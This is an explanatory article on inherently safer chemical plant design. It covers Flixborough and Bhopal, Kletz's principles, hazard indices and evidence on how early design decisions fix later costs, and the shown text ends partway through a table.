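# Early design choices and the slow industrial adoption of inherently safer design

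## Inherently safer design and the stages of a plant project

Inherently safer design is an approach to chemical engineering in which designers remove or reduce a hazard by changing the plant itself. They use less of a dangerous material, a safer material, milder conditions or a simpler process. The more usual practice is to leave the hazard in place and control it with add-on protection, such as alarms, relief valves and operator checks. Advocates have argued since the 1970s that the best time to make such design changes is while a plant is still a concept, and most agree that industry has been slow to do so.

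### Flixborough and Kletz's response

The idea took shape after an explosion on 1 June 1974 at Flixborough, in eastern England, where the Nypro works made caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. According to Turney's *Flixborough*, one step of the process oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with air in a row of six large reactors at 155°C. Cyclohexane boils at about 81°C at atmospheric pressure, so only the pressure in the reactors kept it liquid, and any that escaped would turn to vapour and spray at once. In late March the staff found a crack 1.8 metres long in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe, without making an engineering drawing or calculating the forces on the flexible bellows at either end. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded with a force Turney puts at 15 to 45 tons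 of TNT. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, records 28 workers killed, 18 of them in the control room, and 36 injured on the site, with 53 more injuries reported outside it.

The official Court of Inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, which in its view had ruined a "well designed and constructed plant". Turney judges that a proper system for controlling modifications, together with sound design of the changes, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

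Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much to leak. He recalled in a Chemical Processing article, *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), that the process converted only 6% of the hydrocarbon fed to it. The plant had to recover and recycle the other 94%, nearly sixteen tonnes for every tonne that reacted. A more efficient process would have needed a much smaller inventory (the quantity of material a plant holds).

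The two diagnoses are compatible but lead to different remedies. Better control of modifications makes a leak less likely, whereas a smaller inventory limits the damage from any leak, including one with an unforeseen cause. Reducing the inventory is also harder. Kletz mentions one company that began research on how to do so in this process but gave up when it realised that there was already excess capacity.

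Kletz made the general case in a 1977 lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry, "What you don't have, can't leak", published the next year. According to the National Research Council's *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012), he argued that companies should question whether they need large stocks of flammable or toxic material, and whether their processes need high temperatures and pressures, before they turn to safety systems. In a passage that Dennis Hendershot reprinted in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), Kletz complained that designers had "given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever the design called for, though he did not want a ban on large inventories.

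### The four principles

The most common scheme for finding safer designs comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. It has four headings: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives plant examples for them.

Minimizing means reducing the amount of energy or hazardous material in the system. A European company used phosgene, a highly toxic gas, to make fine chemicals, and stored many tons of it between the unit that produced it and the unit that consumed it. The company then developed a continuous phosgene unit that could start up quickly and feed the gas directly to the consuming process, which made the intermediate storage unnecessary.

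Substitution can mean using a safer material or different chemistry. For many years manufacturers made acrylate esters by the Reppe process, which involves acetylene (reactive and flammable), carbon monoxide (toxic and flammable), nickel carbonyl (toxic and a suspected carcinogen) and hydrogen chloride (toxic and corrosive). Most producers now oxidise propylene instead. Propylene is also flammable, and Hendershot calls the newer process inherently safer rather than inherently safe.

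"Moderate" means using a hazardous substance in a less dangerous form, or under gentler conditions, when it has to stay in the process. One plant that used pure, anhydrous ammonia for neutralisation changed to a 28% solution in water. This reduced the distance that a hazardous cloud would travel downwind after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the details of the leak.

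Simplifying a process removes parts that can fail and steps that people can get wrong. A process for methyl acetate originally needed a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. Engineers reduced it to three columns by carrying out reaction and distillation in a single vessel, which also eliminated many condensers, reboilers, instruments, pipes and flanges.

The headings overlap. Hendershot labels the methyl acetate case "moderating", although he discusses it under simplification. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, Kletz's own list was intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Intensification is another name for minimizing, and attenuation is another name for moderating.

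### Removing a hazard and controlling it

Edwards (2004), in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?*, illustrates the difference by comparing a bungalow with a two-storey house. Stairs are the major cause of serious accidents in the home. The owner of a two-storey house can fit a handrail, good lighting and a child gate, which may make the stairs safe enough, but someone can still fall if a tread rots. A bungalow has no stairs, so preventing such falls doesn't depend on the owner's care.

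Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (1992), a glossary from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines a hazard as a physical situation with the potential to cause injury or damage, and a risk as the likelihood of a specified unwanted event. The bungalow lacks the hazard of stairs, so it doesn't need a handrail to lower the risk of a fall.

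Suppose that operators come close to overfilling a storage tank once a year, and that a switch meant to stop the pump fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of a spill is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century. The switch makes a spill a hundred times less likely, provided that somebody keeps testing it, but the tank's entire contents could still escape in some other way. A smaller tank limits the size of the worst possible release, and the National Research Council counts such a limit among the distinctive benefits of inherently safer processes.

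Safety measures fall into four classes, which engineers usually prefer in this order: inherent, passive, active and procedural. The last three are add-on protection. The inherent measure against fire is to use a material that does not burn. Fire insulation on a vessel is passive because it works without anyone or anything having to act, but Kletz points out in *Inherently Safer Plants* that it can fall off, or that a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. A water spray is active because a person or a device has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Training operators and rehearsing an emergency plan are procedural measures, which depend on people doing the right thing.

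The order reflects how reliable and robust the measures tend to be, though Hendershot says it holds "usually (but not always)". Engineers disagree over whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherent or passive, but Hendershot, in CEP, considers the question unimportant so long as the design is appropriate. No plant can do without the lower classes entirely. For example, gasoline is useful because it burns, so a refinery will always need some way to control fire.

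### Safer with respect to which hazard?

A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard and in comparison with a particular alternative. Early refrigeration systems, for example, used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable; light hydrocarbons, which are flammable; or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons to eliminate these dangers to people nearby, and succeeded. Scientists later discovered that these compounds could harm the environment, and industry began to phase them out. One replacement, isobutane, is flammable like the early hydrocarbons, but Hendershot describes home refrigerators that use as little as 120 grams of it.

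Process plants involve the same kind of trade-off. Carbon dioxide can replace a flammable, toxic solvent for extraction, but it only works at high pressure. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, give the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which can help to limit a runaway reaction but gives off more vapour and may catch fire more easily. No general rule settles these conflicts, so designers have to assess each hazard and then judge the design as a whole. Someone responsible for a single hazard may well dislike the result.

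### What is decided at each stage

Companies divide projects in different ways, and the stages overlap. A common sequence is research, preliminary engineering, basic engineering, detailed engineering, construction and operation. Here, "concept stage" means the work before detailed engineering, while the product, the chemistry and the main process steps are still undecided. In practice, this is mainly research and preliminary engineering.

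In the research stage, chemists and planners choose the product and the process route, the sequence of reactions that turns raw materials into that product. The choice between the two ways of making acrylates is made at this stage. So was a choice behind the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a pesticide plant leaked a toxic intermediate that another route to the same product would have avoided.

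Preliminary engineering, which many companies call conceptual engineering, turns a route into a process. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, the team defines the process scheme, the main equipment and its layout, and the inventories of raw materials, intermediates and products the plant will need. This is the time to ask whether a better catalyst would permit milder conditions, or whether avoiding a by-product would remove the need for a purification step. Teams compare several concepts and drop the weaker ones until one remains, a phase that IChemE guidance calls "concept select".

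Basic engineering, or front-end engineering design, develops the chosen concept into a basis for the contracts that follow. Engineers firm up the layout, including the distance from hazardous units to occupied buildings, and decide between one large production line and several smaller ones. Some of the Flixborough deaths trace back to such decisions. Nypro's control room stood close to the process and had brick walls and a heavy concrete floor overhead.

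By the detailed engineering stage, designers are working on individual vessels, pumps, pipes and instruments, and the remaining safer options are smaller in scale. Edwards notes that a distillation tower filled with packing holds less liquid than one with trays, and is usually smaller and cheaper. Shorter or narrower pipes also hold less, and a sensible arrangement of controls makes mistakes less likely. Contractors make few further choices about hazards during construction because they buy and erect what the drawings specify.

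Operation lasts far longer than the other stages and involves its own decisions about procedures, maintenance and retrofits, which are changes to an existing plant. The temporary pipe at Flixborough was a retrofit. Retrofits can also make a plant inherently safer. After Bhopal, many companies cut their stocks of toxic intermediates at existing sites. Hendershot says it is never too late for the approach to matter, though he too thinks the best opportunities for safer basic chemistry come in early research and development.

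### HAZOP, quantitative risk assessment and ALARP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review in which a team goes through the plant diagrams line by line. The team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature or pressure, and looks for deviations that could be dangerous or stop production. The method grew out of work at ICI in the 1960s. Flavell-While reports that a team there spent three days a week for four months on the design of a single phenol plant.

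A team normally carries out a HAZOP in detailed engineering, or late in basic engineering, because the study needs fairly complete diagrams. For that reason, Chemical Processing's *Use HAZOPs Properly* treats it as a check on a design whose major choices were settled long before. Other reviews cover the earlier stages. Chemical Industry Journal's *Hazard Studies* lists eight kinds of study across the life of a plant. The first, on inherent safety, takes place during research.

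Quantitative risk assessment is a calculation of risk from the estimated frequency and consequences of accidents. For a person at a given spot, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by the probability that it would harm someone there, and adds up the products:

individual risk = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

The full calculation needs inventories, a layout and a list of equipment, so analysts usually do it during basic and detailed engineering and may repeat it for a working plant. They can do a rough version at the concept stage. Even the full version is generally accurate only to within an order of magnitude, according to IChemE's glossary.

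British law expects employers to reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples, in which £1 million is obviously too much to spend on preventing five bruised knees but obviously not too much to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

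The ALARP test applies from the comparison of early designs to the end of a plant's working life, but its result can change over that time. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors that a measure necessary on a new plant may not be reasonably practicable on an existing one, even if it has become good practice for every new plant. Whether a retrofit is reasonably practicable depends on the site, the level of risk and the cost of the work.

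## Why choices narrow after the concept stage

The case for acting early rests on the order in which engineers make decisions. A plant's worst hazards follow mainly from its product, chemistry and operating conditions. Designers settle these first, and later decisions depend on them. Removing a major hazard late in a project therefore means undoing finished work, and changes that avoid this tend to remove less of the hazard. Each step in this argument is reasonable but has exceptions.

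Hazards come from the chemistry partly by definition. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines a hazard as "an inherent physical or chemical characteristic" that can cause harm. Phosgene is toxic in any pipe, so a better pipe cannot remove the hazard. Edwards concludes that a company can avoid major hazards only by fundamentally changing the product, raw materials, chemistry or production process. But the danger to people also depends on how much phosgene the plant holds, how near they are to it and how often it leaks, and engineers decide some of this quite late. In *How to integrate inherent SHE in process development and plant design*, Mansfield, Turney and colleagues report that pipe fittings and small connections tend to dominate estimates of leak frequency ("SHE" stands for safety, health and environment).

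Designers choose the product and chemistry first because they cannot size a reactor without knowing what reaction it is for. Mansfield and Cassidy point out in *Inherently safer approaches to plant design* that a company can avoid some hazards before it chooses any chemistry, for example by selling an insect repellent instead of an insecticide, or a water-based paint instead of a solvent-based one. In their view, the team has made most of the decisions that affect inherent safety by the end of the concept stage.

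Later work is based on these choices. Once chemists have picked a solvent, engineers size the condensers and vents for it, choose seals that resist it and space the equipment to suit its fire risk. Changing the solvent would mean repeating most of those calculations. IChemE cites solvents, raw materials and even heat transfer fluids as examples of choices that are difficult to change later in a project.

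Safety specialists often arrive after this point. Mansfield and colleagues interviewed more than 20 European companies and found that only around a third had brought in a specialist by the design stage. For many, the first structured review was a HAZOP of the detailed design. Dalzell and Willing write in *Safer design* that formal risk assessment can also lag behind the design and so make risk management retrospective.

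### Fewer options, higher costs and smaller gains

Engineers often conflate three claims about late changes: that fewer options remain, that each change costs more, and that each change reduces risk by less. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Heikkilä's doctoral thesis, *Inherent safety in process plant design* (1999), reprints a table in which Kletz matched the features of a safer plant to the stages at which a design team should discuss them. Smaller inventories, safer materials and milder conditions belong to the concept and flowsheet stages. By the time the team has line diagrams, which show individual pipes and valves, the topics include equipment that tolerates mistakes, valves whose position is easy to see and parts that nobody can assemble wrongly. The table records an experienced engineer's judgement, not a count of options. Most of the early options remain possible later, since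 a company can always tear down a plant and build another, but they become too expensive. The claim that options narrow therefore depends largely on the claim that changes become more expensive.

According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the start of a project is the best time for inherently safer design because the company has not yet chosen a technology or built anything, and customers have not committed to a product with particular characteristics. Later changes involve more people and organisations. In a letter that Edwards quotes, the process designer Stanley Grossel recalled telling his managers that a process was hazardous and needed changing. They replied that it was too late, because the company had already spent too much time and money, and told him to add whatever safety equipment was necessary.

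Managers had a good reason to keep a bad design if changing it meant paying for the same work twice and starting production late. The money they had already spent was not in itself a reason. Mansfield and Cassidy cite an estimate that designers commit up to 80% of a plant's cost by the conceptual flowsheet stage, though committing that money does not necessarily fix the plant's hazards.

The claim about risk is the weakest. Mansfield and Cassidy expect detailed design to offer many improvements but no dramatic change in the basic risk. For example, detailed design is a good time to make a plant easier to operate and maintain, which makes errors less likely. Most late changes fit that description, but companies can make a large cut in inventory at any time, as they did at many plants after Bhopal. Late changes may also seem less effective than they could be because companies seldom consider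 big ones by then.

### Two routes to carbaryl

The plant at Bhopal made carbaryl, an insecticide. Edwards puts the immediate deaths in the 1984 disaster at between 2,000 and 8,000, depending on the source. The gas that killed these people was methyl isocyanate, an intermediate, and the plant had 40 tonnes of it in storage. Manufacturers can make carbaryl from the same three raw materials in two different orders:

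- **With methyl isocyanate:** methylamine reacts with phosgene to form methyl isocyanate, which then reacts with 1-naphthol to form carbaryl.
- **Without it:** 1-naphthol reacts with phosgene to form a chloroformate, which then reacts with methylamine to form carbaryl.

Both routes use phosgene, so neither is free of toxic gas, but a plant that follows the second never contains any methyl isocyanate. A company chooses between them at the research stage. If it chooses the first, its process engineers can still decide how much methyl isocyanate to store. Edwards thinks the Bhopal plant should not have stored any. By the detailed design stage, the remaining choices concern equipment such as the tanks, alarms, scrubber and flare. These may contain or destroy a leak, but they cannot make the substance less toxic.

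Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, knew both routes from its own experience and had commercial and environmental reasons to prefer the more dangerous one. It made carbaryl without methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, from 1961 to 1977, and changed to the methyl isocyanate route in 1978. Its unit for making methyl isocyanate at Bhopal started up in 1980, according to the National Research Council. The Council also reports that the old process was highly corrosive and produced considerable waste, and that new American laws on air and water pollution added to the pressure to abandon it. The change also raised the yield based on naphthol from 86% to 92%. The University of Hertfordshire describes the route without methyl isocyanate as more costly.

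Later owners of the Institute plant found it hard to replace the existing process. They identified 29 ways of making methyl isocyanate and evaluated four in detail. All four produced it as a gas, whereas the plant's pesticide units used a liquid, and nobody had run any of them on a similar scale. Impurities could have caused aldicarb, one of the plant's pesticides, to clump in farmers' equipment. A new process would also have required a fresh review by the Environmental Protection Agency, and farmers might have switched to other products in the meantime. Most of these obstacles arose because the company had already built a business around very pure, liquid methyl isocyanate.

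The owners could still reduce the stock. Around 1990 Rhône-Poulenc considered giving each pesticide line its own generator, and the National Research Council lists expected inventories of only about 20 to 140 kg per line. But an accident could then have started in four places instead of one, and the company designed a new plant but did not build it. In 2009 Bayer, which owned the site by then, announced a $25 million project to cut the maximum stock from about 91 tonnes to 18 and eliminate above-ground storage. However, smaller stocks force operators to stop and restart the units more often, which is when accidents are most likely.

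DuPont made a much bigger change. Its plant in La Porte, Texas, had used methyl isocyanate from Institute to make the insecticide methomyl, until transport restrictions after Bhopal cut off the supply. By June 1985, six months after the disaster, DuPont had developed a process that made methyl isocyanate as a gas and consumed it almost immediately. The plant needed no storage for the chemical and held only a few pounds of it at any time. This is good evidence that a late change can remove most of a hazard, though DuPont could no longer carry on as before.

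### The design paradox

Designers have the most freedom when they have the least knowledge, which may limit how much use they can make of that freedom. Hurme and Rahman called this the design paradox in *Implementing inherent safety throughout process lifecycle* (2005). According to Heikkilä, a team in preliminary design knows the raw materials, products and by-products, a rough capacity, the main phases of the process and a rough range of temperatures and pressures. It doesn't yet know the sizes of the vessels or the arrangement of the pipes. The team can do only part of the hazard identification and none of the other usual steps in a risk analysis.

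The philosopher David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but cannot foresee why they should. By the time they see the need, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car, whose most serious problem, according to an early British Royal Commission, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

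The two problems differ in what people don't know. Collingridge was concerned with social effects that appear only after millions of people have adopted a technology. Chlorofluorocarbons fit that pattern, since their makers could not have learned about the damage to the ozone layer by studying the refrigerators that used them. A designer choosing between the carbaryl routes was in a better position, because the toxicity of methyl isocyanate does not depend on the layout of the plant. Much of the information relevant to choosing a process route is in handbooks before the project begins. The designer mostly lacks engineering detail, which has more effect on the likelihood of a release than on the nature of the substance released.

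Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later. A chemical company can do something similar by keeping a second route in development until it has tested the first. This costs research money but makes it cheaper to change course.

### When acting early is cheaper

A small model gives an idea of how sure a designer has to be. Suppose that fixing a hazard costs 1 unit at the concept stage and k units later, and that the hazard proves real with probability p. A company that acts early pays 1 unit whatever happens. A company that waits pays k units, but only if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is pk. Acting early is cheaper when

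pk > 1, or p > 1/k

If the cost of a change rises twentyfold (k = 20), a designer should act once the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1/20, or 5%. At a 10% chance, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, compared with 1 unit for making the change now. If the cost only doubles (k = 2), the threshold is 50%, and the same designer should wait, at an expected cost of 0.2 units.

The model assumes that early and late fixes work equally well, that neither has side effects, and that the company discovers the truth before anyone gets hurt. It also assumes that the company knows k and values future money as highly as present money. Relaxing these assumptions can move the threshold either way:

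- An accident may happen before the late fix. If a real hazard brings an expected harm of h units in that time, the threshold falls to 1/(k + h). With k = 2 and h = 8, it is 10% instead of 50%.
- The early fix may fail because designers know so little. If it works with probability e, and the company must pay for the late fix when it fails, the threshold rises to 1/(ek). With k = 20 and e = 0.5, it is 10% instead of 5%.

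In this model, information can be worth paying for. If k = 20 and p = 4%, waiting costs an expected 0.8 units, slightly less than the 1 unit it costs to act. With a perfect test at the concept stage, the company would spend 1 unit only in the 4% of cases that need it, for an expected cost of 0.04. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.76 units for the test. No real test is perfect, but even a rough one could be worth having if it is cheap.

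### How Heikkilä's index works

The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center (2002) identified two challenges for inherent safety: measuring it well enough to compare designs, and building it in early. An inherent safety index is meant to address both with a score that ranks process routes by hazard, using only information available at the concept stage. Methods that companies had used for years, such as the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, need a site plan and equipment details. In 1993, Edwards and his colleague Lawrence published a prototype index that scored seven properties of a route, including its yield. Heikkilä dropped yield and added other properties, such as heat of reaction, corrosion and equipment type.

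Her index has a chemical part and a process part. The user scores each route on every line of the following table, where a higher score means a greater hazard.

| Subindex | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical part** | | |
| Heat of main reaction | 0–4 | 0 up to 200 joules per gram; 4 from 3,000 |
| Heat of side reactions | 0–4 | Same scale |
| Chemical interaction | 0–4 | Worst unintended reaction on the site; 4 for fire or explosion |
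| Flammability | 0–4 | Flash point and boiling point |
| Explosiveness | 0–4 | Width of the range of concentrations that can explode in air |
| Toxic exposure | 0–6 | Workplace limit; 0 above 10,000 parts per million (ppm), 6 at 0.1 ppm or less |
| Corrosiveness | 0–2 | 0 for carbon steel, 1 for stainless steel, 2 for anything better |
| **Process part** | | |
| Inventory | 0–5 | Tonnes, with separate scales for the process area and storage |
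| Temperature | 0–4 | 0 for 0–70°C; 4 above 600°C |
| Pressure | 0–4 | 0 for 0.5–5 bar; 4 for 200–1,000 bar |
| Equipment | 0–4 | Most dangerous item; up to 3 outside the process area |
| Process structure | 0–5 | 0 for a recommended standard design; 5 if similar designs have had major accidents |

The user follows a worst-case rule throughout. The hottest point in the process sets the temperature score, and the most dangerous piece of equipment sets the equipment score. For flammability, explosiveness and toxicity, the user adds the three scores for each substance separately and keeps only the largest sum. Carbon monoxide, for example, scores 4 for flammability, 3 for explosiveness and 3 for toxicity, a total of 10. Since nobody knows the size of the vessels yet, the user estimates the inventory from the flow of material and a nominal stay of one hour in each vessel. The rest is addition:

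chemical index = main reaction + side reaction + interaction + largest (flammability + explosiveness + toxicity) + corrosiveness

process index = inventory + temperature + pressure + equipment + process structure

total index = chemical index + process index

Heikkilä demonstrates the method on a plant that makes acetic acid from methanol and carbon monoxide. She scores the reaction and distillation sections separately and leaves process structure for a later calculation. The reaction section scores 1 for its main reaction, 2 for side reactions, 4 for interaction, 10 for carbon monoxide and 2 for corrosion, giving a chemical index of 19. Inventory, temperature, pressure and equipment add 3, 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 29. The distillation section totals 19. It has no reactions and no carbon monoxide, and it runs at 4 bar instead of 30. An engineer could have guessed which section was more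 hazardous, but the breakdown also shows where the ten-point difference comes from.

### Comparing rival routes

The carbaryl routes are a harder test. With handbook values for the main substances, methyl isocyanate scores 3 for flammability, 2 for explosiveness and 6 for toxicity, a total of 11. Methylamine scores 4, 1 and 4, a total of 9. Phosgene doesn't burn, so it scores only 6, all for toxicity. If no solvent or by-product scores higher, the route with methyl isocyanate gets 11 for its worst substance, and the safer route, which avoids it, gets 9. The gap is only two points because both routes use methylamine. A full comparison would also need the heats of reaction, the operating conditions and the inventories.

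*Studying the relationship between inherently safer design and equipment reliability* (Ade, Liu and Mannan, 2017) compared five routes to acetic acid using a score based partly on Heikkilä's. Acetaldehyde oxidation, which once supplied most of the world's acetic acid, scored as inherently safer than low-pressure carbonylation, which now supplies more than 90% of it. But acetaldehyde oxidation also needed more downtime for repairs. Ade, Liu and Mannan warn that a route with safer chemistry could carry more risk overall, because many accidents happen during maintenance, start-up and shutdown.

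Researchers have often used methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass, as a test case because manufacturers can make it in many ways. Edwards and Lawrence scored six routes in 1993. The established commercial process, the acetone cyanohydrin route, uses hydrogen cyanide and came out worst. A route from tert-butyl alcohol came out best. In 2005 Rahman, Heikkilä and Hurme applied three indices to methyl methacrylate and compared the results with expert judgement. The rankings were broadly similar, with more agreement about the best and worst routes than about those in between. This is encouraging, but most chemists would be wary of hydrogen cyanide without an index.

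### Weights, sums and disagreements

The most common complaint is that the weights are arbitrary. Heikkilä allows up to 6 points for toxicity but only 2 for corrosion. She based these ranges on her own judgement and on a survey in which Edwards and colleagues asked eight safety experts which factors mattered most. The list of keywords the experts worked from included nothing about equipment or the arrangement of the process, so the scores for those rest on her judgement alone. Hendershot objected that users of such an index have to accept its developer's opinion of how much each hazard matters relative to the others. If they change the weights, they can no longer compare their results with anyone else's. He preferred to assess each hazard separately and use a formal decision method to weigh the results. Heikkilä replies that any index that gives a single total needs weights, including the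 widely accepted Dow index, and that users should study the separate scores before deciding.

Adding the scores causes a deeper problem than the choice of weights, because it treats a point for one hazard as equal to a point for another without any basis. Each toxicity point above the second represents a tenfold reduction in the safe concentration, while a single pressure point can represent a rise from 20 bar to 30. Addition can also rank chemicals strangely. Carbon monoxide scores 10 and phosgene 6 because carbon monoxide also burns, even though the workplace limit for phosgene is hundreds of times lower.

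Heikkilä's index adds the scores for quantity and toxicity, although their effects should multiply, since a tonne of poison is worse than a gram. On its scale for storage areas, 40 tonnes scores 1 and anything up to 10 tonnes scores 0, whatever the material. If Bhopal's methyl isocyanate had been the only material in storage, removing all of it would have lowered that score by only one point.

Two indices can also disagree when they use the same data. Ade and colleagues take their equipment scores from Heikkilä, but they multiply each score by the number of items and add the results, while she counts only the worst item. Ten ordinary pumps score 10 by their method and 1 by hers, and one compressor scores 3 by both, so the two methods rank the pumps and the compressor in opposite orders. Ade and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements built into their index may not match those of other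 indices or of experts.

They also cite a 2015 comparison in which Heikkilä's index and another called i-Safe agreed strongly with other indices and with expert opinion. Some of that agreement may come from shared sources. Heikkilä took her pressure limits from the Dow index and her toxicity limits from ICI's Mond index, and Edwards and Lawrence based some of their scores on similar tables in those two indices.

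The National Research Council found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety. The existing indices were still at an early stage of development, and industry had made little use of them and had not accepted their value. In a survey that Edwards cites, most respondents did not know them. *Inherent safety assessment* (2020) adds that a total score may hide the exact cause of a hazard, and that users often choose one option from a list when they could have improved it. Mansfield and Cassidy proposed simpler tools for the earliest steps. In one of them, chemists, engineers and safety experts go through each stage of the reaction, suggest alternatives and mark each one as better, worse or no different for safety. The method gives no total score, but if a team marks a new solvent as worse because it needs high pressure, the team can then ask whether another solvent would avoid the problem.

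## Studies of how far early decisions fix later costs

Engineers often justify early design work with a chart of two curves. One shows how much of a project's cost the company's decisions have already committed it to spend, even if it has not yet paid. It rises steeply during the concept stage and then flattens. The other shows the cost of making a change, which starts low and climbs steeply as the project goes on. If both are right, a company that leaves safety until detailed engineering can influence little of the cost and will pay heavily for every change. The evidence behind the curves is uneven, and hardly any of it comes from chemical plants.

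### The origin of the 80% figure

Mansfield and Cassidy estimated that a company can commit up to 80% of a process plant's cost by the conceptual flowsheet stage. That figure is a maximum, not an average, and the only source they cited for it is the notes of a one-day symposium held at Bootle in 1992 as part of their own project for HSE. They acknowledged the lack of cost data. They thought inherently safer plants should be cheaper to build and run, but that companies would want hard evidence, and they suggested comparing the costs of such plants with those of conventional ones.

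Manufacturers have a similar rule of thumb, that product design determines 70% to 90% of manufacturing cost. Ulrich and Pearson (1993), who had often used the rule themselves, looked for its source in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?* They traced one textbook's figure of 70% to a trade magazine, and then to an internal study at Ford. A Ford employee told them the study was "just an informal survey" and was reluctant to base much on it. Another common source was a review of 2,000 part drawings at Rolls-Royce, where engineers found that 80% of the opportunities to reduce cost required a change to a part's design. The 80% is a share of these opportunities, which together may be much smaller than the total cost. If they were all the same size and added up to 10% of the cost, the design changes would have saved 8%.

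### Determined cost and avoidable cost

Ulrich and Pearson also doubted that the rule had a clear meaning. One common reading is that the lowest possible manufacturing cost of a finished design is 80% of the highest. But there is no highest possible cost, because a badly run factory can scrap almost everything it makes.

Ulrich and Pearson's other objection, which matters more for safety, is that designers may determine a cost without being able to avoid it. Suppose an electrical component costs $10 and contains $8 of gold. The design determines at least 80% of the cost, but if every workable design needs the same amount of gold, a better designer cannot save any of that $8. They remark that a company making such a component might gain more from skill in trading gold than from better design.

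Hazards also differ in whether designers can avoid them. A refinery that makes gasoline cannot avoid flammable material, but a maker of carbaryl could avoid methyl isocyanate. When a large share of cost or hazard depends on the design concept, designers have a reason to look for alternatives early, but a good alternative may not exist.

To estimate how much cost designers can really influence, Ulrich and Pearson took apart 18 automatic drip coffee makers. All of them brewed in the same way and, according to Consumer Reports, made equally good coffee. The researchers counted the parts, measured the plastic, estimated assembly times and asked suppliers for prices. They then calculated what each design would cost to make in six hypothetical factories, a well-run one and a badly run one in each of three economic environments. If Cᵢⱼ is the cost of making design i in factory j, then:

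design range for factory j = highest Cᵢⱼ − lowest Cᵢⱼ, across all designs

manufacturing range for design i = highest Cᵢⱼ − lowest Cᵢⱼ, across all factories

Across the factories studied, the choice of design affected cost slightly less than the choice of factory. Design could matter more for a company with fewer factories to choose from. In one scenario, a company could use a well-run factory in an expensive country, or either a well-run or a badly run one in a cheap country. Its costs varied by up to 31% of the average depending on the factory, and by up to 48% depending on the design.

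The most expensive design, a Krups, would cost $14.54 to make in a badly run factory in an expensive country. Moving production to an equally badly run factory in a cheap country would reduce this to $9.73. Keeping the original factory but matching the design of the cheaper Rowenta would reduce it to $9.72. With a better design, a cheaper location and better management, the cost would fall to $4.98. In this example, redesign saved about as much as relocation, but neither accounted for close to 80% of the cost.

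*Assessing the Importance of Design Through Product Archaeology* (Ulrich and Pearson, 1998), the version of the study published five years later, puts the range in cost due to design at about 50% of the average cost. Ulrich and Pearson thought the most plausible explanation was that some companies were better at design. In Wharton Magazine's *The Inside Story of Product Design*, Ulrich said that he could find no correlation between a coffee maker's estimated cost and its price, and that the Rowenta was both attractive and the cheapest to make.

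These costs come from a model that leaves out most factory overheads. More seriously, "design" here includes details such as the thickness of a plastic wall and the number of screws, while every machine uses the same basic technology. A chemist who chooses a process route chooses the basic technology. Ulrich implied in the magazine that the differences would have been larger if he had varied the technology too. The coffee makers are therefore evidence against the 80% rule as a general law, but they cannot show how much of the cost a company fixes at the concept stage.

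Researchers at Aston University questioned whether anyone can assign a fixed share of cost to design. Barton (1997), in *Evaluating the impact of design decisions on the financial performance*, described design as a chain of decisions running from the concept through the details to the processes that make and support the product. These chains affect one another, so he simulated a whole business, including its customers and suppliers. In 2001 he, Love and Taylor used this idea to dispute the 70% figure. They argued that a company should assess a design against the business as it is and will be, not an idealised version of it. For example, a part that saves material may still be a poor choice if it needs a machine that is already busy all day. Barton, Love and Taylor, in *Evaluating design implementation strategies using enterprise simulation*, also criticised the habit of justifying design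 methods by savings that are easy to count, such as raw materials and assembly steps.

### Two drone programmes

Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development*, studied records of actual changes at an aerospace company that spent seven years and 275 person-years developing two unmanned aircraft. From 264 change requests, failure reports, and review and design documents, they identified 58 cases in which the design had missed one of the project's 211 requirements.

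To find when each error was made, Tan and colleagues worked backwards through the project schedule with the company's engineers, from the activity that revealed the problem to the decision that caused it. In one case, an avionics module reached 55°C in a test, although its limit was 50°C. They traced this to inadequate thermal analysis during design, and the company proposed moving an air scoop. Two people classified the errors by stage and largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement). Tan and colleagues then counted how many activities the company had to repeat because of each error, and how many it would have had to repeat if it had noticed the error immediately.

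| Stage in which the error arose | Activities in the stage | Activities with an error | Rework multiplier | Share of work and expected rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the concept freeze | 17 | 59% | 13.0 | 33.5% |
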